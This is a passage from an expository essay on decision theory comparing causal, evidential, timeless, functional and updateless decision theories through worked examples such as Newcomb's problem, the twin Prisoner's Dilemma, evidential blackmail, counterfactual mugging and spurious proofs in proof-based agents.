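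The gum case tests whether a theory that recommends taking one box must also recommend giving up gum. As before, 89% of carriers of the gene die if they chew gum and 99% die if they don't. For everyone else, the death rates are 8% with gum and 11% without.

Before drawing the graph, Yudkowsky asks why carriers of the gene would chew more gum than other people. If everyone had read the research and reasoned causally, everyone would chew gum, and chewing would no longer be evidence of anything. He therefore stipulates that people without the gene run a simple evidential computation, E, and avoid gum, while carriers run a different computation, X, and chew it.

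```
E      = output of the evidential computation   ("avoid")
X      = output of the other computation        ("chew")
gene   = present or absent
choice = X if the gene is present, otherwise E
death  = h(gene, choice)
```

The gene is a gating variable, a variable that determines which of several computations a system runs. It has arrows to the choice and to death, but none to E or X. A gene can influence which computation a person's brain runs, but not what that computation returns, just as pressing different keys on a calculator doesn't change the product of 678 and 987.

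Suppose someone decides by means of X and assigns probability *p* to carrying the gene. Setting X to "chew" gives a risk of death of 0.89*p* + 0.11(1 − *p*). Setting X to "avoid" gives 0.99*p* + 0.11(1 − *p*). Neither setting affects *p*, because the gene is not downstream of X. Chewing lowers the risk by 0.1*p*, so the agent chews. If *p* is one half, the risks are 50% and 55%. The causal calculation gave 48.5% and 55%. Its figure for chewing is lower because intervening on the act makes people without the gene chew too, whereas X does not influence them.

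An EDT agent thinks, "If I avoided gum, I would probably not have the gene." On this graph, if X returned "avoid", every carrier would avoid gum. The whole population would then avoid it, so avoiding gum would not be evidence about anyone's genes.

However, an agent that knows it is running X also knows that it has the gene, so *p* should be 1. The verdict is the same, but then the agent learns nothing about its genes from its choice, and there is no puzzle left. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* makes this argument about a similar smoking problem. The agent can observe that it likes cigarettes, which already reveals the gene, as in the tickle defence. Yudkowsky adds that an agent that cannot observe its own utility function is "taking a step outside the timeless decision theory as formulated". The puzzling version of the gum case, with *p* below 1, seems to need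 such an agent.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and work through the smoking version for an agent that cannot tell what it wants. A lesion causes cancer and also determines which of two utility functions the agent has, and therefore which of two decision functions it runs. Smoking is worth $1,000 to those with the lesion and is the better choice by *p* × $1,000. But they then call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it, partly because the correlation would disappear if everyone in the population reasoned like the agent. The same trouble arises in Arbital's version, in which a parasite makes people fond of petting cats.

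The gum problem is therefore weak evidence for TDT over its rivals, especially since CDT also recommends chewing, as does EDT for an agent that knows its own motives. But it does show that an agent can take one box without treating the gene as something it controls, because the predictor's forecast depends on the agent's computation and the gene does not.

### Worlds the agent knows to be impossible

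Yudkowsky also argues that CDT involves a kind of mistake that TDT avoids. Suppose a causal decision theorist called Bob has watched a thousand rounds of Newcomb's problem. When Bob sees a player take only the opaque box, he confidently predicts that it contains a million dollars. But when his own turn comes, he cuts his act off from its causes and concludes that if he took only the opaque box, he would get nothing.

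Yudkowsky objects that Bob has stopped using the graph that predicted all the other rounds and treated himself as a special case. If the predictor works by running a copy, Bob is also imagining a world in which the same computation returns "one box" in one place and "both boxes" in another. That is like imagining that 678 × 987 is 669,186 in Mongolia and 669,168 on Neptune. Limited reasoners often have to consider impossible worlds. Before anyone had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, mathematicians could reason sensibly about what would follow if it were false, but Bob can see that his world is impossible while he is imagining it.

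Yudkowsky admits that a TDT agent also imagines impossible worlds. Its computation has only one possible output, so every other output it considers is logically impossible. The difference is supposed to be that the agent does not yet know which outputs are impossible.

I doubt whether this difference can bear much weight, and so would anyone who asks how ignorant the agent really is.

Newcomb's problem is easy enough for an agent following TDT that it can foresee its own answer about as well as a reader of the table above. Yudkowsky replies that the agent does not strictly know its decision as long as it admits "the tiniest possibility" that more thought would change its mind. But Bob can admit an equally tiny possibility that the copy malfunctioned, and then the world he imagines is not strictly impossible either. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a mismatch between forecast and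 choice is unusual but possible.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider an agent that is almost certain that it will take one box and that the box is full, and ask why it doesn't take both. They answer that, to evaluate taking both, the agent must still imagine its decision function returning "both boxes" and the predictor forecasting this. Their answer does not rely on the agent's ignorance. They accept that this is a counterpossible, a conditional whose "if" part is logically impossible. An agent that had proved what it would do would have to reason the same way, and the inconsistency in its imagined world would be as visible as the one in Bob's.

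The remaining disagreement is about which facts to hold fixed while imagining a different choice. Bob gives up the link between the copy and the original, while an agent following TDT keeps the link and changes the output that both share. Yudkowsky defends the TDT approach by inviting Bob to take one box, just once, and see what happens. Bob would find a million dollars, contrary to his prediction. Yudkowsky also gives the causal theorist's reply, which is that the proper test is for some outside force, unknown to the predictor, to press the one-box button for Bob. Bob's prediction would then be correct. Yudkowsky concedes that claims about decisions nobody makes are unfalsifiable in all three theories.

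A more damaging objection to CDT is that its hypotheticals can lead an agent to turn down something it knows to be valuable. Yudkowsky and Soares adapt a story in which Death, who predicts people perfectly, tells a man in Damascus that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, and he values survival at $1,000,000. Death will be waiting in whichever city he chooses. Since CDT treats Death's location as independent of the man's choice, one city or the other always seems to offer at least an even chance of survival. Someone then offers him a truly random coin for $1, which even Death cannot predict. Tossing it to choose a city would give him a 50% chance of living. If he follows CDT, he declines, because he calculates that his chance is already at least that good. Yet he believes all along that he will die without the coin. The objection rests on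 this gap between what he believes and the hypotheticals he uses to choose, whether or not he can see a contradiction.

### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017, keeps the intervention on a logical node. Its formula is

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax_a E(V | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = a)).

Here P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for its graph, x for its observations and V for the value of the outcome, while "argmax_a" means the *a* that makes the following expression as large as possible. FDT appears on the left as the action the agent takes, and inside the do( ) as the name of a node in the agent's own graph. That node stands for whatever the procedure returns when given these inputs. Since all the inputs are filled in, the node represents a computation in Yudkowsky's earlier sense, although the 2017 paper uses the term "functions".

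With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, do(FDT = one box) makes the probability of a full box 0.99, and do(FDT = both boxes) makes it 0.01. The expected values are $990,000 and $11,000, the same as under EDT. Unlike EDT, FDT still gives $11,000 for taking both boxes when the agent is already certain of taking one, because the agent intervenes instead of conditioning on an event of probability zero.

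The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between types and tokens helps explain how FDT differs from CDT. The word "banana" contains three tokens of one type, the letter *a*. An agent following CDT intervenes on a token, its own act here and now. An agent following FDT intervenes on the type, and therefore on every instance of the same decision, including the one in a predictor's model.

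Such an agent tracks what they call "subjunctive dependence". When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. Causal dependence is supposed to be a special case. If a scribe writes down whatever a calculator displays, what she writes depends causally on the calculator's output. It also depends subjunctively on the output, because she would have written something different if the output had been different.

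This example does not quite fit the definition, since the scribe is copying a number, not computing a sum. It makes sense if subjunctive dependence covers everything that would differ if the function returned something else. On a graph, intervening on the function's node changes the systems that compute it and then, through ordinary causal arrows, whatever those systems affect, including the scribe's page. This also explains why FDT and CDT agree in everyday cases, where nobody is copying or predicting the agent and its decision function affects the world only through its own act.

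After conditioning on its observations, an agent following CDT intervenes on its act, while an agent following FDT intervenes on the node for its function's output given those observations. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and a predictor with 99% accuracy fills the second only if it predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. If the agent sees the million dollars, CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes. An agent following FDT considers what its function returns on seeing a full box, and that output influences whether the box is full. Assuming the agent would take both boxes if it found the second one empty, returning "one box" is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. Returning "both boxes" is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so the agent leaves the $1,000.

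TDT already behaved this way in at least one case. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, a selfish driver finds someone dying in the desert and will give them a lift only if he expects them to pay $100 on reaching the city. Once there, a passenger who follows TDT pays, reasoning that the driver would otherwise have left them behind. Yudkowsky gets this result by having the agent recompute anything it knows about the consequences of its output. FDT builds a similar step into the formula. Arbital gives a later version that chooses a whole policy (a rule that maps observations to actions), as Wei Dai's updateless decision theory does. It describes TDT as a special case, in which the agent computes ordinary counterfactuals on a causal model that includes logical nodes.

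Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer a more general operator that takes any logical sentence and returns the probabilities that would hold if it were true. They do not know how to define one, so their formula takes the graph G as an input. Causal decision theorists also need a graph, but they can use Pearl's methods to infer it from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has developed comparable methods for subjunctive dependence.

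## The view that ordinary causal variables are enough

Nobody knows how to infer subjunctive dependence from observation and experiment, so it would be convenient if decision theory didn't need it. A predictor must base its forecast on something physical, such as the agent's brain, program or past behaviour. We could therefore keep Pearl's causal graphs as they are and intervene on a cause of the act, such as the agent's intention, character or policy, rather than on the act itself. If that variable also causes the forecast, intervening on it changes the forecast too, and the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

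This approach has two advantages. An experimenter can find out what an intervention does by rewriting a program or training a person to decide differently. The agent also needs to suppose only that it had a different program, which is possible, and so avoids the counterpossible that the computation it is running had a different output.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider an agent that asks "What if I made my decisions using a different decision function?" They reply that the agent would still have to imagine its actual function returning something else. Newcomb's predictor forecasts that function's output, so the agent would have to imagine every forecast of it changing to fit the substitute. Their reply works if the imagined swap happens at the moment of choice. But if the swap happens before the predictor examines the agent, the predictor examines the substitute, and the forecast changes by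 ordinary causation.

The logical node is harder to do without when nothing physical connects the two decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two species that independently develop the same theory of rational choice. Suppose each species builds a player that runs the same program, and both players know this. They play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, with the same payoffs as before. An agent following TDT cooperates with its twin because it sets the output that both programs share.

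### Whether an act counts as an intervention

In 1994 Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour suggested that evidential and causal decision theorists use the same formula and disagree only about what kind of event an act is. Schwarz explains in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* that both sides would weight outcomes by their probability given the act, but causal decision theorists would regard the act as an intervention.

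On this account, an intervention on a variable is an event in that variable's *u* term and is therefore independent of the variable's other causes. In Schwarz's example, researchers pay people to take a substance that mainly health-conscious people would otherwise take. The payment is part of the *u* term, so taking the substance is no longer evidence of a healthy way of life. Similarly, one-boxing is evidence of a full box if it results from the disposition that the predictor detected, but not if it results from something independent of that disposition.

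If Meek and Glymour were right, a 25-year-old dispute about rationality would become a factual question about what causes people's acts. Schwarz objects that the required interventions may not exist. The agent's disposition might fully determine the act, and a predictor with 99% accuracy might err only because its evidence of that disposition is imperfect. The act then has no *u* term, so no event corresponds to do(one box). The agent still has to choose, and anyone who wants to program a robot needs a decision theory that applies to such agents.

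A *u* term can also be the wrong sort of cause, one the agent does not control. Suppose random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles occasionally make it take one box regardless of its disposition. The fluctuations are independent of the disposition, as the technical definition requires. But to evaluate one-boxing by conditioning on do(one box), the agent would have to suppose that a fluctuation moved its hand.

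Schwarz takes a third objection from the philosopher Reuben Stern. An agent is certain that its intervention I has no causal connection with some good outcome O, but is unsure how probable each of them is. On one hypothesis both have a chance of 0.9, and on the other both have a chance of 0.1. The agent gives each hypothesis a probability of 1/2, so the probability of O is 0.5. Supposing I raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.9, and the probability of O becomes

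0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Without I, it would be 0.18. If the agent conditioned on interventions, it would therefore choose an act for the sake of an outcome it knows the act cannot affect.

Stern's remedy is to evaluate the act separately under each causal hypothesis K and then average the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(K) Σ u(x) · P(x | do(a), K).

Schwarz argues that the do( ) operator is now redundant. In Newcomb's problem, one hypothesis can specify that the opaque box is full and another that it is empty. Under either hypothesis, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, even if the agent just conditions on the act. This approach is essentially the causal decision theory that David Lewis and Brian Skyrms proposed in the early 1980s.

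Schwarz's version recommends defecting against an isolated twin, since defecting is worth 1 more whether the twin cooperates or defects. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* likewise describes a prisoner and her clone for whom confessing is the dominant act. On Meek and Glymour's proposal, a player who regards its move as an intervention also defects. A player who regards its move as an ordinary event defects too if its graph contains only physical variables and it knows the starting state of both machines, because the two moves are then independent, like the calculators' displays on the unconnected graph. To cooperate, it needs probabilities that a purely physical graph cannot supply.

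### The decision as a common cause

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that causal decision theorists should take one box. He had defended two-boxing since 1976, using an account he considers very close to Meek and Glymour's. He now distinguishes an act from the decision that causes it, and gives the decision its own node, which represents the whole complex of beliefs and desires that results in an intention.

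He introduces the idea with a puzzle from the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you sick for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks your intention, and the reward doesn't depend on whether you go on to drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink, and since you know this in advance, it seems you cannot form the intention. Spohn replies that you can decide before midnight, provided the decision includes a resolve not to reconsider. The decision then causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. Since $10,000 outweighs a few hours of sickness, you decide to drink, and at noon you do.

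His graph for Newcomb's problem has the same form:

```
decision = f1(u1)
forecast = f2(decision, u2)
act      = f3(decision, u3)
payoff   = g(act, forecast)
```

Every arrow in Spohn's graph is an ordinary causal one, and the decision itself causes both the act and the forecast. Ellery Eells had also included a node for the decision, but in his graph an unknown factor causes both the decision and the forecast. An agent aware of its own decision learns nothing more about that factor from its act, so it takes both boxes.

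The agent still has to choose an act, so Spohn works out what graph remains when we remove the decision node. The forecast and the act remain correlated, so they need an arrow between them. Spohn draws it from act to forecast, although the usual rule would draw it from the earlier event to the later one. Under the usual rule, the agent would take both boxes, because choosing an act cuts every arrow into it, including the one from the forecast. Spohn argues that the side effects of a decision should count equally whether they come before or after the act, because their timing makes no difference to the causal structure. His "shadow arrow" looks like backward causation but only records that the two events had a common cause. An agent that intervenes on its act in this graph takes one box.

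The direction of the shadow arrow determines the answer, so Spohn's argument about timing matters a great deal. The argument is convincing if the decision really comes before the forecast. He also shows that the argument does not turn his theory into EDT. If a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, he advises smoking. If the desire itself causes cancer, by a route other than smoking, he advises against smoking, because a rational person would not have the desire.

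Spohn acknowledges that players in Newcomb's problem often hear about the boxes only after the predictor has made the forecast, which makes it hard to see how their decision could have influenced it. He suggests that they were committed to one-boxing all along and discover this by deliberating, much as people have a settled belief about whether there are polar bears in Africa before anyone asks. Yudkowsky's Andy would therefore have to be committed to his choice by 7 a.m., when the experimenters copy him. If he makes up his mind only after hearing the recording, his decision cannot have caused his copy's choice. A model with a logical node doesn't require this earlier commitment, because Andy and his copy can both begin the relevant calculation after the copying.

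### Spohn and the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma

In *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia*, Muehlhauser (2012) credits Spohn with discovering TDT's decision rule before Yudkowsky. Spohn and Yudkowsky both add a node for the agent's deliberation to a causal graph and choose the value of that node with the highest expected utility. A commenter on the post objects that Spohn had no good argument for cooperating in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because he lacked the idea that a decision is the output of an algorithm and that instances of that algorithm are logically correlated.

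The objection is partly fair. Spohn had tried to justify cooperation in 2003 with what he calls dependency equilibria. In such an equilibrium, each player maximises expected utility conditional on its own act, given a joint probability distribution over both players' acts. If the distribution makes the acts match, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. Spohn therefore has a theory on which cooperation can be rational, but it takes the correlation between the acts as given, and for isolated twins that correlation is what needs explaining.

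The graphs in Spohn's 2012 paper can support cooperation between players who see each other. He points out that decisions have effects besides the acts they lead to, since people reveal their intentions through facial expressions and gestures. So one player's decision can influence the other's. But an isolated twin's decision has no effect on the other player. When we remove the node for that decision, no shadow arrow to the other player's move remains, so the twin defects. A common upbringing would not change this, because it would have the same position as the unknown factor in Eells's graph. The comment is therefore right about twins who have no contact.

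### The act, the innards and the algorithm

Salamon's *Decision theory* (2009) compares three variables an agent could intervene on: its act, its "innards" and the output of its algorithm. The innards are the physical circuitry between what the agent senses and what it does.

| The agent intervenes on | Newcomb's problem | Isolated twin |
|---|---|---|
| Its act | Both boxes | Defect |
| Its innards | One box | Defect |
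| The output of its algorithm | One box | Cooperate |

An agent that intervenes on its innards reasons that, if it had circuitry that takes one box, the predictor would have seen this when scanning the agent's brain and filled the box. In Salamon's Prisoner's Dilemma, the opponent is Clippy, a fictional AI that cares only about paperclips. The agent that intervenes on its innards cooperates only if having cooperative innards would physically cause Clippy to cooperate, for example because Clippy can scan them. An agent that intervenes on its algorithm's output also cooperates when Clippy cannot scan anything, if Clippy is likely enough to be running the same algorithm.

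In the comments, a reader asks what a graph with both the algorithm and the innards would look like. The reply gives a chain from the algorithm's output to the innards and from the innards to the act. This graph shows why the innards are not enough. The algorithm's output influences the innards of both twins, so an agent using the graph will correctly expect its twin to make the same move. But if the agent intervenes on its own innards, it cuts the arrow to them from the shared output, so the intervention doesn't affect its twin. This is the same mistake as intervening on the act, made one step upstream.

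CDT+E, an informal proposal, keeps the intervention on the act and adds "entanglement" links between agents. In one version, two agents are entangled over a pair of decision problems if, given any beliefs they might share, they would make the same choice in each. When an agent supposes that it cooperates, it also supposes that any agent entangled with it cooperates. Isolated twins meet this condition, so they cooperate.

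Pearl's notation already includes a two-headed arrow, which stands for hidden common causes. An intervention at one end of such an arrow has no effect at the other, so CDT+E needs a new rule that extends the supposition to the other end. If the rule applied to every correlation, the agent would give up chewing gum because chewing is correlated with the gene. The definition of entanglement prevents this, because a gene does not choose anything. But whether two programs would return the same choice for any shared beliefs is a mathematical fact. The links therefore depend on the same sort of fact as a logical node, and record it less compactly. Connecting every pair among ten copies of an agent would take 45 links, while a single logical node would need only ten arrows.

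Still, an agent might learn such links from experience, but nobody knows how to do this for logical nodes in general. Suppose several copies of a learning program each control a robotic arm, and each copy sees all the arms move in unison. A copy could easily come to model itself as moving every arm, and would need further evidence to learn that it is wired to only one. It could also learn false links this way, if something else had made the arms move together.

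### Policies as variables

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) treats variables upstream of the act more systematically. In a mechanised causal graph, every ordinary variable has an additional parent, its mechanism, which determines how it responds to its other parents. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, the policy influences both the act and the mechanism of the forecast. The policy therefore replaces the vague "frame of mind" in the usual causal graph, and an agent that intervenes on its policy takes one box.

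Policy nodes also remove a difficulty about predictors who reveal their forecasts. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts the million in the second if it forecasts that the agent will take only that box. An agent whose rule is to take only the second box exactly when it is empty will make every forecast wrong. A graph for this case would need arrows from the act to the forecast and from the forecast back to the act, which makes a loop. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the loop by making the forecast depend on the agent's policy. The predictor can, for example, forecast what the agent would do on seeing a full box.

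MacDermott and colleagues also describe how an experimenter can find the effect of an act by assigning acts to similar agents at random, in a way that no predictor could have foreseen. The experimenter can find the effect of a policy by randomly assigning policies instead. An agent could use these results to choose a policy without any logical node. They call this theory updateless CDT, where "updateless" means that the agent evaluates whole policies without first conditioning on what it has observed. Like FDT, it takes one box whether the boxes are opaque or transparent.

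The two theories differ over the twins because "my policy" is ambiguous. A causal model must specify how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it. For rain or a sprinkler, both are usually obvious. But suppose that two players have the same source code, which a compiler turns into each player's policy. We could intervene on "my policy" by changing what the compiler produced for one player, or by changing how the code compiles wherever it occurs.

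| | Physical model | Logical-causal model |
|---|---|---|
| What the intervention changes | The result of compiling the code for one player | The result of compiling the code everywhere |
| Arrows | From the code to each player's policy | From one player's policy to its twin's |
| Effect on the twin | None | The twin's policy changes to match |
| Recommended move | Defect | Cooperate |

Both models fit the same record of players who always make matching moves, and differ only in their predictions about an intervention. Updateless CDT uses the physical model and defects, while FDT uses the logical-causal model and cooperates.

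Experimenters know how to carry out the first kind of intervention. MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent could find out the effects of the second. This is a strong argument for physical variables. Their defenders can also explain cooperation in some versions of the twin prisoner's dilemma. If both players' policies come from a single source file, an engineer could change the file before it is compiled, and the change would affect both players. An agent that chose by intervening on the file would therefore cooperate.

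Isolated twins run the same program but have no common source file, because two engineers on different planets happened to write it independently. Editing one copy doesn't change the other, so even an agent that intervenes on its source file defects. A defender of physical variables could accept this and reply that identical programs nearly always have a common origin. But consider two pairs of players that are now physically identical in every detail, although one pair came from a single file and the other arose by coincidence. The players in each pair are equally certain to make matching moves, yet an agent that intervenes on the file should cooperate in the first pair and defect in the second.

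### Personal decision theory

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) also treats the way an agent decides as an ordinary variable. It uses structural equations like those for the sprinkler, and represents an agent as a particular set of values for all the *u* terms. It adds one variable for the decision theory the agent follows and another for the agent's beliefs about the model, which keeps what agents believe separate from what is true.

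Sjölander defines CDT as maximising the average utility the population would have if everyone performed the act, and EDT as maximising the average utility among those who do perform it. Sjölander instead proposes personal decision theory (PDT), under which agents should maximise the utility they expect they themselves would have if they performed the act. Suppose 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% would be better off not smoking. If everyone followed CDT and had accurate beliefs, everyone would smoke, and 60% would get the better result. If everyone followed PDT and knew which group they were in, everyone would get the better result.

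Sjölander compares the theories by asking what average utility would result if a policy-maker could get everyone to follow a given theory, for example through education. PDT is optimal by this standard if the beliefs that each theory relies on are correct and the theory an agent follows affects the agent's utility only through the agent's act.

Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption, because the predictor may detect which theory an agent follows. PDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes, since an agent's act does not affect the forecast. EDT recommends taking one box if the predictor is accurate enough. If the policy-maker switches everyone from EDT to CDT, average winnings rise only if the probability of a two-boxing forecast rises by less than the small sum divided by the large one. With $1,000 and $1,000,000, that limit is 0.001. The policy-maker should therefore teach EDT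 if the predictor is at all good at detecting decision theories. PDT still recommends that each agent take both boxes, much as some two-boxers recommend cultivating a disposition to take one box but think it would be a mistake to act on it.

Sjölander leaves interactions between agents to future research, but the definition of PDT implies that twins will defect. An agent's act does not affect its twin's move, so defecting is worth 1 more whatever the twin does, and two twins who follow PDT get 1 each. A policy-maker who could teach both would do better to choose a theory that makes them cooperate, and teaching it would be an ordinary physical intervention with two effects. If the twins are isolated, a policy-maker on one planet can reach only one player, who will get more if taught to defect.

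## The view that no causal graph is needed

Isolated twins make the same move because they run the same program, which is a fact about mathematics. TDT represents this fact as a node in a causal graph and traces its effects along arrows. Wei Dai proposed using the fact without a graph. On this view, an agent can use its mathematical knowledge to work out what else would be true, or probably true, if its own program returned a certain output.

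### Conditioning on a logical fact

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009) treats the agent as a program, S, which takes all its memories and sensory data as an input X and returns an output Y. The world is a larger program that calls S, and every part of it that calls S with X receives the same Y. The choice of Y can also have consequences where the world program doesn't call S. It determines what a different subroutine returns if that subroutine's output always matches S's output, or just the first bit of it.

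Dai assumes that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which estimates how the world program would run for each possible output. The agent picks the Y with the highest value of

EU(Y) = Σ U(E) · P_Y(E),

where E ranges over the possible histories of the world program and P_Y(E) is the probability of E if S returns Y. Dai described this approach as an "evidential" counterpart of TDT. The agent provisionally accepts a statement about its own output as an axiom, then revises its probabilities for everything else.

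Conditioning directly handles computations that are related but not identical. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let *q* be the probability that the other player cooperates given that the agent's program returns "cooperate", and *r* the probability given that it returns "defect". Cooperating is worth 2*q* and defecting is worth 3*r* + (1 − *r*) = 1 + 2*r*, so the agent cooperates if *q* exceeds *r* by more than one half. Against an opponent who makes the same move 90% of the time, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2. The two values are equal at 75%. The agent needs only *q* and *r*, whether its opponent is a rough copy, a simulation or a stranger with similar habits. Using a graph would first require deciding which nodes the two programs share and what makes their moves differ the other 10% of the time.

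Dai thought this simpler than TDT and asked what advantage surgery on a graph was supposed to have. One answer is that conditioning uses every correlation, including those between a choice and the reasons for it. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action, and would take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. When the agent conditions on taking the best action, it infers that cosmic rays have probably damaged it, and that it would pay a large sum to have itself reset. It may therefore rank the best action below the poor one. Purely logical correlations can mislead in the same way, as Drescher's example of the numbered actions showed.

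### Evidential Blackmail

The most expensive mistake of this kind in Soares and Fallenstein is in a problem called Evidential Blackmail. An AI agent that trades shares assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal at a company it has invested in. The scandal would cost the agent $150 million. An honest researcher, who has the agent's source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher sends the agent a message demanding $100 million in exactly two cases: if there is no scandal and the agent would pay on receiving the message, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The message explains all this but does not reveal which case has occurred.

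An agent that has received the message and conditions on its own act concludes that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, and that if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. It therefore pays. But paying does nothing to prevent a scandal, and the researcher can collect the money nearly every time.

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
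| Agent that would pay | Gets the message, loses $100 million | No message, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Agent that would refuse | No message, loses nothing | Gets the message, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

Soares and Fallenstein offer this as a case that Eells's defence of EDT does not cover. A causal graph handles it, because no arrow runs to the scandal from the payment or from the computation that decides whether to pay. Intervening on either leaves the probability of a scandal unchanged, so the agent refuses to pay.

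The table also suggests a remedy that needs no graph. Before any message arrives, the chance of a scandal is 0.4% whether the agent is disposed to pay or to refuse. If the agent conditions on its disposition at that stage, it compares the two expected losses in the last column and chooses to refuse. So conditioning leads to the mistake here only if the agent first updates on the message and then treats its act as further evidence.

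### Choosing a policy first

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which grew out of Dai's post, includes this remedy. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the best agent as the one with the best policy, judged by the agent's initial beliefs. When the agent receives an observation, it does what that policy prescribes.

Dai's own example is a problem called counterfactual mugging. An agent has $100. A predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin and, if it lands heads, asks the agent for the $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Let *q* be the probability of that prediction if the agent's program returns "pay" on seeing heads, and *r* the probability if it returns "refuse". The expected final balances are

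pay: ½ × 0 + ½ × (100 + 10,000*q*) = 50 + 5,000*q*,

refuse: ½ × 100 + ½ × (100 + 10,000*r*) = 100 + 5,000*r*.

Paying is better if *q* exceeds *r* by more than one percentage point, so Omega need not be a good predictor. An agent that has updated on seeing heads considers only the first term in each sum and keeps its $100. According to LessWrong, CDT and EDT agents both refuse at that point, although they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked before the toss.

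Dai's first version ignores the coin in this sense, but still chooses an output for one input at a time. Dai later noticed that this can fail when identical agents need to act differently. Suppose that one copy receives the input 1, another receives the input 2, and they win a prize only if their outputs differ. Each copy can work out that its output is related to the other's, but that gives neither a reason to be the one that returns A. The corrected version compares whole mappings from inputs to outputs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes it as

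EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where *f* is a mapping and M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the agent implements it. Both copies find the same best mapping, say "A on 1 and B on 2", and each looks up its own input.

An agent can choose policies without tracking logical consequences. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with two more cases of blackmail. In the first, a researcher can release a computer virus that will cost both sides $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, and will release it only if confident that the agent would pay. A version of CDT that chooses policies refuses to pay, so the researcher leaves it alone. In the second case, called Retro Blackmail, the researcher predicts the agent's behaviour from a stolen copy of its original code, and the agent has a chance to rewrite itself before the researcher decides. The agent would benefit from making itself refuse,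 because the researcher would foresee the refusal. But CDT, even when it chooses policies, treats what the researcher deduces from the old code as causally independent of what the agent does now. The agent therefore doesn't rewrite itself, and depending on how one draws its graph, it might pay up to $49 million to avoid doing so. To see why the rewrite would help, it has to recognise that the researcher is reasoning about the same program.

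### Searching for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein's proof-based UDT leaves this recognition to formal logic. It takes two programs as inputs. A() is the agent's program and returns a policy, while E() is the environment, which contains the agent and returns an outcome. The procedure works through a list of outcomes, from best to worst:

1. For the best outcome, *o*, go through the available policies in order. For each policy π, check whether there is a proof in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, of the statement "if A() = π, then E() = *o*".
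2. Return the first policy for which there is such a proof.
3. If there is none, move on to the next outcome. If the list runs out, return the first policy.

Soares and Fallenstein run the procedure on the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. The procedure first looks for a proof that some policy gets the agent 3. It finds none, because the agent cannot get 3 by cooperating, and if it defects, its copy does too and it gets 1. The procedure then looks for a proof that some policy gets the agent 2. It finds a proof that if A() returns "cooperate", both players cooperate and get 2 each, so the agent cooperates.

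Nobody told this agent that it was facing a copy. The environment's code contains the other player, and any proof that cooperating yields 2 must establish that the other player's program returns the same move. The copy can be disguised or written in another programming language, as long as a proof exists. For TDT, by contrast, somebody has to identify the two programs as instances of one computation before drawing the node. This agent's procedure also solves Retro Blackmail, where the possible outcomes are losing nothing, $100 million or $150 million. There is a proof that if A() refuses, the researcher will foresee this and the agent will lose nothing.

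The procedure defines the best policy but is not a usable algorithm, because no computer can determine in general whether a proof exists. It also requires certainty, and there may be no proof that any policy leads to a particular outcome if the environment involves chance or contains other agents who are searching for proofs about this agent.

Being able to prove things about an opponent can even be a handicap. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Vladimir Slepnev, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down, and otherwise both get nothing. A human who has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor writes down 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and settle for 1. The agent does so, and the human gets $9 while the agent gets $1.

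### Spurious proofs

The more serious difficulty is the meaning of "if" in these proofs. In formal logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is. A program returns only one policy, so every statement about what follows if it returns a different one is true.

Soares and Fallenstein's example has three policies, High, Med and Low, which lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1. The agent's program always returns Low. Suppose the procedure searches for the best policy available to this agent and checks Med before High.

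1. Peano Arithmetic proves that A() = Low, since that is all the program does.
2. It therefore proves that A() is not Med.
3. It therefore proves "if A() = Med, then E() = 3", because the "if" part is false.

The procedure starts with the outcome worth 3, finds this proof and recommends Med, which is in fact worth 2. It could equally have proved that Med is worth 1.

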